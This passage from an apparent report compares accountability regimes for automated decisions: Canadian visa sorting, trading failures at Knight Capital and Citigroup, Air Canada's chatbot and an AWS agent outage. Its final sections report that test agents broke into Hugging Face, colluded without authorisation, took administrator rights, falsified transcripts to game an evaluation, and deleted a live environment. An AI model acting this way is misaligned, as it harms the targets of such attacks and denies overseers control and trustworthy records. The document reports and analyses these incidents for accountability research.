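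A department must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. If the department scores at least 80 per cent on precautions, it takes 15 per cent off its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: I (little or no impact) up to 25 per cent, II (moderate) up to 50, III (high) up to 75, and IV (very high) above that.

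The Government of Canada last amended the directive in June 2025. The table is based on its draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and the adopted wording may differ in detail.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | In plain language | In plain language | Also directs people to the published explanation | As level III |
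| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service | As level II | As level II |
| Published peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | Software may decide; people can override it | As level I | A person makes the final decision | As level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

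The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no notice for level I systems, and its table of duties required no special approval for levels I and II. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials among the aims of the 2025 amendments.

The scoring has some odd effects. A system with 90 risk points, or 53 per cent, is in level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department scores well on precautions, the total falls to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to level II. The department can then do without a human final decision, the precaution that would matter most to many applicants, because it has taken other precautions. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to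 a question, so a risk that nobody has looked into can add as few points as one that has been ruled out.

Departments do the scoring themselves, but they have to repeat the assessment before the system goes into use and publish the result. Outsiders can then at least see the answers and dispute them.

### Two applicants and one sorting system

The visa system began in 2018 as a pilot for online applications from China, according to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. In January 2022, IRCC (2022) announced it was extending the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. The system relies on rules that officers developed and on a decision tree, a trained model that sorts each application using a series of simple tests.

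Visitors to Canada must be both eligible and admissible. To be eligible, they must show, among other things, that they can pay for the trip and will leave on time. They are inadmissible if something such as a criminal record bars them from the country. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, the software can approve the eligibility of a routine application, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. The remaining applications are sorted by complexity and go to officers, who decide both eligibility and admissibility.

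Lucía and Samuel are two invented applicants. Lucía visited Toronto in 2023, went home on time and wants to visit again. Her application may well count as routine, since IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of certain people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years. The software could find her eligible without an officer judging whether she can afford the trip. Samuel has never travelled abroad, so an officer will probably have to decide whether he would go home after his visit. IRCC says the software cannot refuse him or recommend refusal.

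According to the official assessment, officers do not know the sorting rules or receive the system's analysis. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared that assessment with applicants' own accounts. Unlike Allegheny's call screeners, who saw a score and had to decide how much to trust it, visa officers have no score to defer to, which ought to reduce automation bias. But if routine applications arrive with eligibility already approved, an officer who receives Samuel's without that approval can tell that the software did not classify it as routine, and she might read it more suspiciously. IRCC could test this by giving some officers a mixture of files without any automatic approvals and comparing how often they and other officers refuse similar applicants.

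Little case-level choice remains in deciding Lucía's eligibility, although an officer who comes across something relevant can reopen the question. She benefits from this and is unlikely to complain. Samuel still gets a human decision, but he may wait longer for it than she does. Das and colleagues object that the efficiency gains go mainly to people whose cases were already easy. That is true of the automatic approvals, but each one also frees an officer's time, which IRCC could spend on applicants like Samuel. Whether it does so depends on how managers allocate staff, which the sorting rules do not determine.

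### The official assessment and the peer review

IRCC published its assessment on 21 January 2022, three days before it announced the extension, and rated the system level II (IRCC, *Inquiry of Ministry*, 2023). The directive does not require a human decision at that level, but IRCC's policy is that only officers can refuse an application.

In the assessment, IRCC rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", because the software only sorts applications and makes favourable findings. IRCC reported consulting academics, immigration lawyers and the privacy commissioner's office. It also described bias tests, audit trails and a log of overrides, but noted repeatedly that much of this material was not public. It gave little detail about which facts the model uses or what makes an application complex, partly because only nine of the form's 65 risk questions ask for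 a long written answer.

The National Research Council, a federal research body, did the peer review. Its reviewers described the modelling approach as "excellent, simple and clear" and supported retraining the model every three months. They also recommended trying more complex models, including neural networks, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

That exchange is a good record of a design-level choice. IRCC had alternatives, rejected them and gave a reason that an investigator could still examine years later. But the review dates from 2018, before the directive existed and about four years before IRCC extended the system to every country. According to the portal entry for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the review does not cover everything the directive requires.

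A newer review could examine what the model learned from past cases. Refusals made up a relatively small share of the training data, and the reviewers discussed ways of rebalancing it. If officers had been too suspicious of applicants from a particular country, the model could learn to treat those applications as less routine, without ever refusing one. IRCC says it has procedures to test for bias. However, Das and colleagues found that the assessment discusses gender but does not substantively address nationality or wealth, the topics applicants ask about most.

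### What applicants try to work out for themselves

To learn what applicants ask, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration in September 2025. They used software to group the posts into 42 topics, then read and coded the three specifically about visitor visas. These made up about 5 per cent of the collection, or roughly 160 posts.

In one, a traveller's friend needed a visa to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours. He reported having C$1,500 for the stop. An officer refused him because his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel", and the person posting asked whether C$1,500 was really not enough. Other users gave advice based on their own cases, such as showing that you own property or getting a letter from your employer about your leave. Some asked whether holding a US visa would speed things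 up.

Waiting was the other main subject. One person wrote that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390, and another had just received an answer after 270. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused once wanted them with her for the birth in November, and was afraid that a second refusal would harm their chances later.

Das and colleagues conclude that the system is transparent mainly to the institutions that run it. Applicants have to guess the criteria from one another's experience. They also face different obstacles depending on their nationality, and delays affect their weddings, jobs and births in ways that the official assessment does not capture. The delays are the most damaging point against that assessment, because IRCC treats the system's effects as reversible, but a visa that arrives late does not make up for a missed birth.

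The study is weaker evidence about the software itself. People who got a visa quickly have little reason to post about it, and the Reddit posters could not tell how the system had sorted their applications. An officer refused the man with C$1,500 and gave a reason in the letter, but the man might have received the same unhelpful letter before 2018.

But that also shows a limit of the directive. Under the 2024 draft, someone refused a service through a level II system should learn how officers used the system's output. IRCC could truthfully answer that the officer never saw the system's analysis, and the man would still not know how much money he needed. CK, the telephone customer in Austria, was entitled to a fuller explanation.

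### A register of 409 systems

In November 2025 the government published a register of its AI systems, which might have helped people discover that software was involved in their case. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 federal organisations. They counted the answers to standard questions, such as who uses each system and who built it. They also coded what officials wrote in the descriptions about data, uncertainty, training, legal rules and human discretion.

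Most entries describe what a tool can do and how much work it will save. About 24 per cent do not specify the system's data, and few explain how staff learn to interpret the results or recognise a failure. One entry covers a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data. The entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a reader cannot tell whether officers must act on a flag or can treat it as advice.

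About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees, but a tool that only employees use can still affect the public, as the border agency's does. Software that sorts visa applications is also a tool for employees.

Das and colleagues also found few completed impact assessments in the register, and they cite research in which only 4 per cent of 303 automated government tools had one that the public could read. The directive covers only tools that play a part in administrative decisions, so departments did not necessarily break the rules in the other 96 per cent of cases. An outsider would struggle to tell which of those tools required an assessment.

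The Government of Canada calls the register an early version, assembled from existing sources such as impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, and says it will use feedback to improve it. That is a fair defence of gaps, but it is conspicuous that the register has no entry under the name Chinook, the processing tool that immigration lawyers complain about most.

### Chinook in the Federal Court

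Chinook is separate from the sorting system. IRCC has used it since 2018 to condense complicated visa files so that officers can decide faster. Lawyers have complained that some officers rely on the condensed version instead of reading the whole application, and refuse people in standard phrases unconnected to the evidence. IRCC replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions.

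None of that would exempt Chinook from the directive, because the scope guide covers software that is not AI and gives the example of summaries that help officers determine eligibility. A better argument may be that Chinook came into use before April 2020, but this would fail if IRCC has significantly changed it since.

In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant refused a work permit argued that the decision rested on artificial intelligence, namely Chinook. The Federal Court judge held that the evidence showed a visa officer, not software, had made the decision. He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, which is more than IRCC concedes about Chinook. But he thought the court's task was still to decide whether the refusal was reasonable in light of the record, regardless of whether the officer had used such a tool.

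This approach helps applicants because they can win without understanding the software. If an officer refuses Samuel for lack of funds and ignores a bank statement in his file, he can ask the court to set the refusal aside on that ground alone. IRCC cannot defend the refusal by blaming Chinook or by arguing, as the Australian tax office did in *Pintarich*, that nobody had reached a decision.

The court might not find out, though, whether the officer missed the statement through carelessness or because the condensed view left it out. If the view left out the same kind of document in thousands of files, each applicant might have to bring a separate case, as people with Robodebts did, about a separate officer's reasons. In SCHUFA, the CJEU asked how heavily lenders relied on the score. A Canadian judge who looks only at whether the refusal was reasonable has less cause to ask how heavily an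 officer relied on a summary.

IRCC has a good case that people still choose. Officials selected an explainable model, and an officer makes every refusal and has to defend it if the applicant goes to court. The critics have a stronger case on accountability for the sorting. IRCC's audit trails may help the Treasury Board Secretariat oversee compliance with the directive, but applicants are not allowed to see them. Under the 2024 draft, departments would also have to document complaints and overrides and correct any problems these reveal. Samuel could complain about a refusal, but he is unlikely to complain about the sorting unless someone tells him how the system classified his application.

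IRCC could answer some of this from records it says it keeps. Its log of overrides might show how often officers reverse an automatic finding of eligibility. Figures on how long officers spend on the other files, and how often they open the full application before refusing, would help distinguish their work from that of Cigna's medical directors.

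## Automated trading, with no human review but a named party responsible

In Canada, an officer still makes every decision to refuse a visa. A stockbroker could not have a person approve every order, because trading software sends orders faster than anyone can read them. Trading therefore tests whether accountability requires a person to decide each case. Financial regulators ask who had a duty to control the software, and seldom who approved a particular order. The rules assign that duty before trading begins.

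### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made share trades that nobody had ordered for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explained how this happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

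The fault was in SMARS, a program that took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might buy them in ten lots of 100. To stop at the right total, it needed a running count of the shares traded.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
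2. In 2005 Knight moved the running count to another part of the software. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when it had completed an order.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
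5. On 1 August, orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails referring to the error "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30, so there was time to find the fault. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the opening, 212 customer orders set off more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Senior staff could see an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could stop the trading. Technicians tried to repair the system while it was still sending orders. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight ended up with about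 $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Although nobody chose any of these trades, people had chosen to leave old code on live servers, reuse the setting, and run SMARS without an automatic limit. Someone could also have disconnected the system during the forty-five minutes, but Knight had never told its technicians when to do so.

### The duties Knight had broken

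The SEC dated the faulty code changes to 2003 and 2005, identified the server the technician missed and counted the emails. Much of that detail must have come from Knight's own records, because no market-wide audit trail existed yet. The technical history mattered more here than in Robodebt, because nobody had concealed anything and investigators mainly had to work out what the software had done.

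The SEC judged Knight under its market access rule, adopted in 2010, which applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. At the time, the rule covered both a broker's own trading and orders that customers sent through the broker's connection. A customer with faulty software and its broker could not each rely on the other to check the orders.

| Duty under the rule | What the SEC found at Knight |
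|---|---|
| Block mistaken orders before they reach the market | No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in |
| Block orders that exceed the firm's capital limits | Knight had no firm-wide limits that could stop an order automatically |
| Manage the other risks of market access | No second person had to check new code, and staff had no guidance for an emergency |
| Keep a written description of the controls | The document was still incomplete, and partly wrong, a year after the rule took effect |
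| Review the controls regularly | Reviewers never considered that SMARS might malfunction |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance every year | The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

None of these duties depends on whether anyone at Knight decided to trade. In *Pintarich*, the Australian tax office won by arguing that no officer had reached a conclusion. That argument would not have helped Knight, because its breach was having inadequate controls. The incomplete document was a separate breach, so Knight could not benefit from keeping poor records.

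Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of what the error had cost it, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its systems. The SEC (2013) said Knight was the first firm it had pursued under the rule. The penalty went to the US Treasury, although Knight's trades had moved the price of 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent and left some other traders with worse prices.

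The firm was the only respondent, and the order names neither the technician nor the chief executive. The technician could easily have become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But the SEC said a simple double-check could have caught the mistake, and it held the firm responsible for not requiring one.

Leaving out the chief executive is harder to justify, because the certificate was meant to make senior management responsible for the controls. The SEC accepted that the wrong wording was an accident and that he believed Knight complied. Eight senior employees had signed similar wording in a report to him, and neither they nor he corrected it. He also signed after hearing that the description of the controls still needed revision. Requiring a signature makes someone responsible in advance, but it doesn't ensure that they have checked anything before signing.

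### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. A person did look at the order before it went out. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the morning.

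The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares. The trader checked the total, but a data feed had failed and the software had substituted a price of minus one. The total therefore appeared as −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected.

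At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and these removed $248 billion of the order. Most were soft warnings, and the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all", without scrolling down. A second box then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

An algorithm began selling the shares in small slices to spread the sales over the day. By 9:10, when the trader noticed the error in another system and cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares had fallen by 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

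The automatic controls had blocked or suspended about 94 per cent of the order by value. The people monitoring trades did much worse. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. Its staff were ringing other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that this team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

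The trader was formally a reviewer, with the authority and all the information needed to stop the order, but Citigroup had made it as easy to dismiss hundreds of warnings as Cigna had made it for a doctor to sign a batch of denials. The FCA blamed the firm for this and called the alert "poorly designed".

Both regulators thought the most important missing safeguard was a hard block on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the London desk got one, set at $4 billion, eleven days after the error. Such a block works by removing the trader's choice. This complicates the view that human judgment is the natural safeguard against automation, though a sensible maximum is easier to set for a share sale than for a family's need for help.

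In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA, describes this as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. As with Knight, the firm paid, and the FCA's account does not name the trader.

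### Putting a name to the trade or the manager

European rules go further than the American ones in identifying who was behind a particular trade. Since January 2018, investment firms in the EU have had to report each transaction to regulators by the end of the next working day. The report identifies the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, and the person or algorithm responsible for how the firm carried it out. The firm must identify each algorithm by a code that it uses consistently and doesn't reuse for another algorithm.

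Britain kept this system when it left the EU. A report on one of Citigroup's mistaken sales would presumably have identified the trader as responsible for the decision and the selling algorithm as responsible for the execution. The algorithm's identifying code lets a regulator collect everything that program has done and ask the firm who was in charge of it. British and EU regulators both consulted in 2025 on simplifying the reports.

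Britain also holds named managers responsible. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank or major investment firm has had a written statement of their responsibilities. The PRA expects these statements to include responsibility for algorithmic trading. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A British bank therefore has to record who is responsible before anything goes wrong, whereas everyone in Heilbrunn's recruitment example could pass that question to somebody else.

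But regulators have rarely used the power. In 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over a failed computer migration. The Citigroup fines a year later were imposed on the firm, although its senior managers were under the same regime. In July 2025 the government proposed making the regime less burdensome, partly by reducing the number of appointments that regulators must approve in advance. It did not propose to end senior managers' personal accountability.

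### The American audit trail and its cutbacks

On 11 July 2012, three weeks before Knight's failure, the SEC adopted a rule requiring a consolidated audit trail, and it approved a plan for the trail in 2016. Previously, regulators had to combine incomplete data from many separate systems to follow an order. Now exchanges and brokers report each step of an order to one database, which links the steps even when brokers split the order or pass it on. Companies whose AI agents hand work to one another will need a similar way to connect each action to the original instruction.

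With such a database, an investigator could have seen 212 orders at Knight turn into 4 million trades, but would still have needed Knight's own records to learn that a technician had missed a server.

The SEC estimated in 2016 that running the audit trail would cost $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was about $249 million. By 2024 the database was taking in 154 trillion events a year. Investors and brokers also worried about what hackers might find in it. The SEC has therefore cut back the audit trail.

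The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (January 2026) ended the collection of customers' names, addresses and birth years and required the deletion of those already stored. Each customer still has an anonymous identifier that works across brokers and exchanges, but a regulator has to ask a broker who the customer is. This slows an investigation a little, but the regulator can still trace who is responsible. The delay seems reasonable in return for not keeping millions of investors' details in one place.

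The cuts in March were meant to reduce costs. In a second order with the same title, the SEC ended the routine next-day linking of orders, though it can still request it. Otherwise, regulators wait until the fifth day after the trade for the final, corrected links. The operators may also delete data more than three years old, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). Three years would have been long enough for the Knight case, which took 14 months from the failure to the penalty, and the Citigroup case, which took two years, but not for that of the French Uber drivers, some of whom waited eight years for a fine.

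On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the audit trail, for which 29 exchanges and associations are now jointly responsible. Umesh (2026), in *SEC moves to reshape Consolidated Audit Trail funding and oversight*, reports that firms would send substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a body it chose, and that Congress would pay. An appeals court struck down an earlier funding arrangement in 2025 (InvestmentNews, *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*, 2025). The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

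The proposal would make one owner responsible for the database instead of many parties, which should make it clearer who must answer for its costs and failures. It would also make the database's funding depend on annual decisions in Congress, where members who wanted lighter enforcement could cut it.

Most firms would have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two clocks that met this standard could differ by 100 milliseconds, and Knight made about 150 trades in that much time. So even a very good audit trail may not establish which of two firms acted first.

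### What welfare and hiring lack

Knight and Citigroup were accountable in Bovens's sense because they had to explain themselves to a forum that could judge and punish them. Knight was accountable even though nobody there had chosen the trades. Its accountability also did not depend on the software following fixed rules. A capital limit stops an order whatever caused it, so it would work on a trained model whose behaviour nobody could foresee, which is the situation behind Matthias's responsibility gap.

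But trading has several advantages that welfare offices and employers mostly lack. The most important is that a trading firm loses money from its own mistakes. Knight's error cost it nearly forty times as much as the penalty did. A broker would want limits on its software even if no regulator existed. By contrast, a false Robodebt looked like a saving to the department that raised it, and a refused claim looked like one to Cigna. An employer whose software rejects a good applicant will probably never find out. In these cases, outsiders have to supply the motive to fix errors, through penalties, compensation or publicity.

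Mistakes are also easier to recognise in trading than in welfare or hiring. A computer can instantly check that a customer who asked for 1,000 shares does not get 19 million. A welfare payment usually has a correct amount too, but working it out may require payslips from each fortnight. In hiring, people disagree about who the best applicant was, so a regulator could compare rejection rates between groups but could not set a hard block on bad decisions.

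A welfare agency could cap the number of notices it sends, and a cap set at the old rate of review would have stopped Robodebt almost immediately. But the officials wanted to send far more notices, so they would have raised the cap, just as a broker raises a limit before making a large trade. Such controls catch accidents like Knight's but do little against a deliberate policy.

Trading also has regulators that can demand records in a standard form and restrict a firm's business. Even these powers can fail for years, as at Citigroup, where the PRA began criticising controls four years before the error. Welfare departments answer to ombudsmen and tribunals that often cannot order a change of policy. Fining a department does little because taxpayers pay the fine, so personal responsibility might matter more in government than in banking.

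There are far too many employers for anyone to supervise them as closely as exchanges. But many of them buy their software from a small number of suppliers, as the case against Workday illustrates. A legislature could require those suppliers to keep records in a common format, with a code for each version of a screening tool, and to let a regulator examine their tests. Workday could withhold its bias tests from Mobley's lawyers, whereas brokers had to write down their risk controls partly so that SEC staff could examine them.

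The rules on trading protect the market as a whole, so they would not be enough for people harmed by a decision. A trader who paid a slightly worse price on 1 August 2012 could probably absorb the loss without an explanation. Someone who has lost a benefit needs the money back and an official who can correct the file, and fining the organisation does not ensure either.

The annual certificate would be the easiest part to copy. A law could require the head of a welfare department to certify each year that every automated rule for raising debts has a legal basis, and to attach the legal advice. In 2015 this would have forced the head of Human Services to either obtain advice on income averaging or sign without it. The Knight case suggests that the legislature should prescribe the certificate's exact wording and have someone outside the department read the attachments.

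## AI agents, and who answers when they act for a company

A broker knows roughly what its trading software is for, so it can set limits on it in advance, but an AI agent is harder to limit. An agent is a program in which a language model takes a general instruction, such as "fix the fault in the billing system", makes a plan and carries it out by running commands, editing files or sending messages, often over many steps. The model works out each step from the instruction and what has happened so far, so nobody writes the rule for that step in the way that someone wrote the averaging rule in Robodebt or the code behind Power Peg.

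People still choose the instruction, the model, the agent's permissions and the points at which it must stop and ask. They are much like the participants who set a dial to "maximize profit" and left a machine to report the die rolls. However, people in several companies may have made these choices. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe a few large suppliers whose general-purpose models go into millions of other firms' systems. A firm that builds such a system may have to answer for the system's failures despite having little control over the model, and may struggle to get answers from the supplier. Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form.

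### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying their ticket. It also linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

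Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which settles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

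In *Pintarich*, the Australian tax office was not bound by a promise in its letter because no official had considered the interest charge. Rivers never asked whether anyone at Air Canada had decided to offer a late refund, because Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care to give accurate information and whether the customer reasonably relied on it. Rivers also did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada did not explain it.

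Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and a company can avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care. Air Canada mainly argued that the correct information was on another page. An airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a similar case, and the customer would bear the cost of the mistake. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which many customers would not have thought to take.

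### The outage at Amazon Web Services

Moffatt could read the chatbot's answer before buying a ticket, but an agent that works directly on a company's systems may act before anyone reads anything.

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour interruption to a service that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran.

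Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The company maintained that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

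The two accounts are compatible on most points, and together they show how many people contributed:

| What happened | Who or what was behind it |
|---|---|
| The plan was to delete the environment | Kiro, according to the newspaper's sources |
| Kiro worked without anyone intervening | The engineers who used it |
| The engineer's role carried too many permissions | Whoever configured the role, whom neither account identifies |
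| AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them | AWS, according to employees |
| Developers were under pressure to use AI tools | Managers, who wanted 80 per cent of developers to use them for coding every week |

Amazon is right that Kiro could not have deleted the environment if the engineer's permissions had been narrower, but the agent still mattered. An engineer working by hand with the same permissions would have had to decide personally to delete a live system, and a manager could later have asked why. The term "user error" also suggests that the engineer was to blame, although someone else may have set the permissions wrongly. A moral crumple zone can form in this way even in a company that never names or punishes anyone.

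Amazon's remedy was more sensible than its label. The company trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. According to the Financial Times' sources, AWS normally required a second person's approval for such changes but had not done so here. How much the new rule helps depends on what the second person sees, because a colleague who lets Kiro work on a live system has not thereby approved a deletion it plans an hour later.

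The reported approval rule often mentioned alongside the Kiro outage concerns separate failures on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon told her that it had no such requirement, and in a separate statement called reports of new approval rules false. It said that only one of the March incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed the tool's inaccurate advice. The tool had based that advice on an outdated internal wiki.

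Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document for a meeting about the failures. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and someone removed the reference before the meeting. If Amazon's account is right, this may have been an ordinary correction, but it could equally have been an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders have no way to tell, whereas after Knight's failure they could read the SEC's findings.

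### What the records of the Hugging Face break-in could establish

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not intended them to do so. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, and publicly took responsibility the next day. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

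The break-in had been public for four days before the company responsible learned that the system involved was its own. Uber and Cigna disputed what their systems had done, but they knew from the start that the systems were theirs.

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

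These records established that about 1,200 agents had communicated without authorisation and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on one internal research model. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test they were taking, and they joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task. Holmes had to use minutes and emails to infer what Australian officials knew, whereas METR could read what the agents had written as they worked. Such text may not reveal everything that drove a model's behaviour, but few human suspects leave a comparable record.

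The records also had problems that a welfare department's files do not:

- They covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main message channel, and most transcripts lacked some small part.
- The agents had falsified entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, as small tests of whether they could. METR found no larger falsification but could not rule it out.
- By 19 July the agents had obtained administrator permissions on the system that held their messages, and OpenAI did not copy those messages until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered them, but could not exclude this either.
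- There was far too much material for three people to read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. These made errors, some of which METR did not catch for some time, and METR could not be sure that they had never lied.

The biggest gap concerned the people involved. METR agreed with OpenAI that it would not assess the effectiveness of the safeguards or of the company's own investigation. Its report therefore gives the names that individual agents used and traces how one assigned work to others, but it was not designed to establish which employees set up the test, approved the agents' access or were supposed to be watching. OpenAI has also not published the exact instruction it gave the agents. The Robodebt documents, by contrast, revealed a great deal about the officials and little about the software's calculations.

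METR also disclosed that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and that it made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. It stands by its conclusions. A royal commission, by contrast, can summon witnesses even if their employer does not want to cooperate.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR interviewed nine researchers but could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The access METR wants is meant to explain the agents' behaviour, but an investigator would also need the approvals, emails and budgets to find out who was responsible for letting them run.

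### California's case that the harm was foreseeable

A state government can demand such documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026 and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names the defendants as the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It reports that the suit relies on a state law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Like most of the regulators in the earlier cases, Bonta sued organisations and no individuals.

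The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's own investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended means, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR had also published a report in May, to which OpenAI contributed, documenting 44 incidents at various developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

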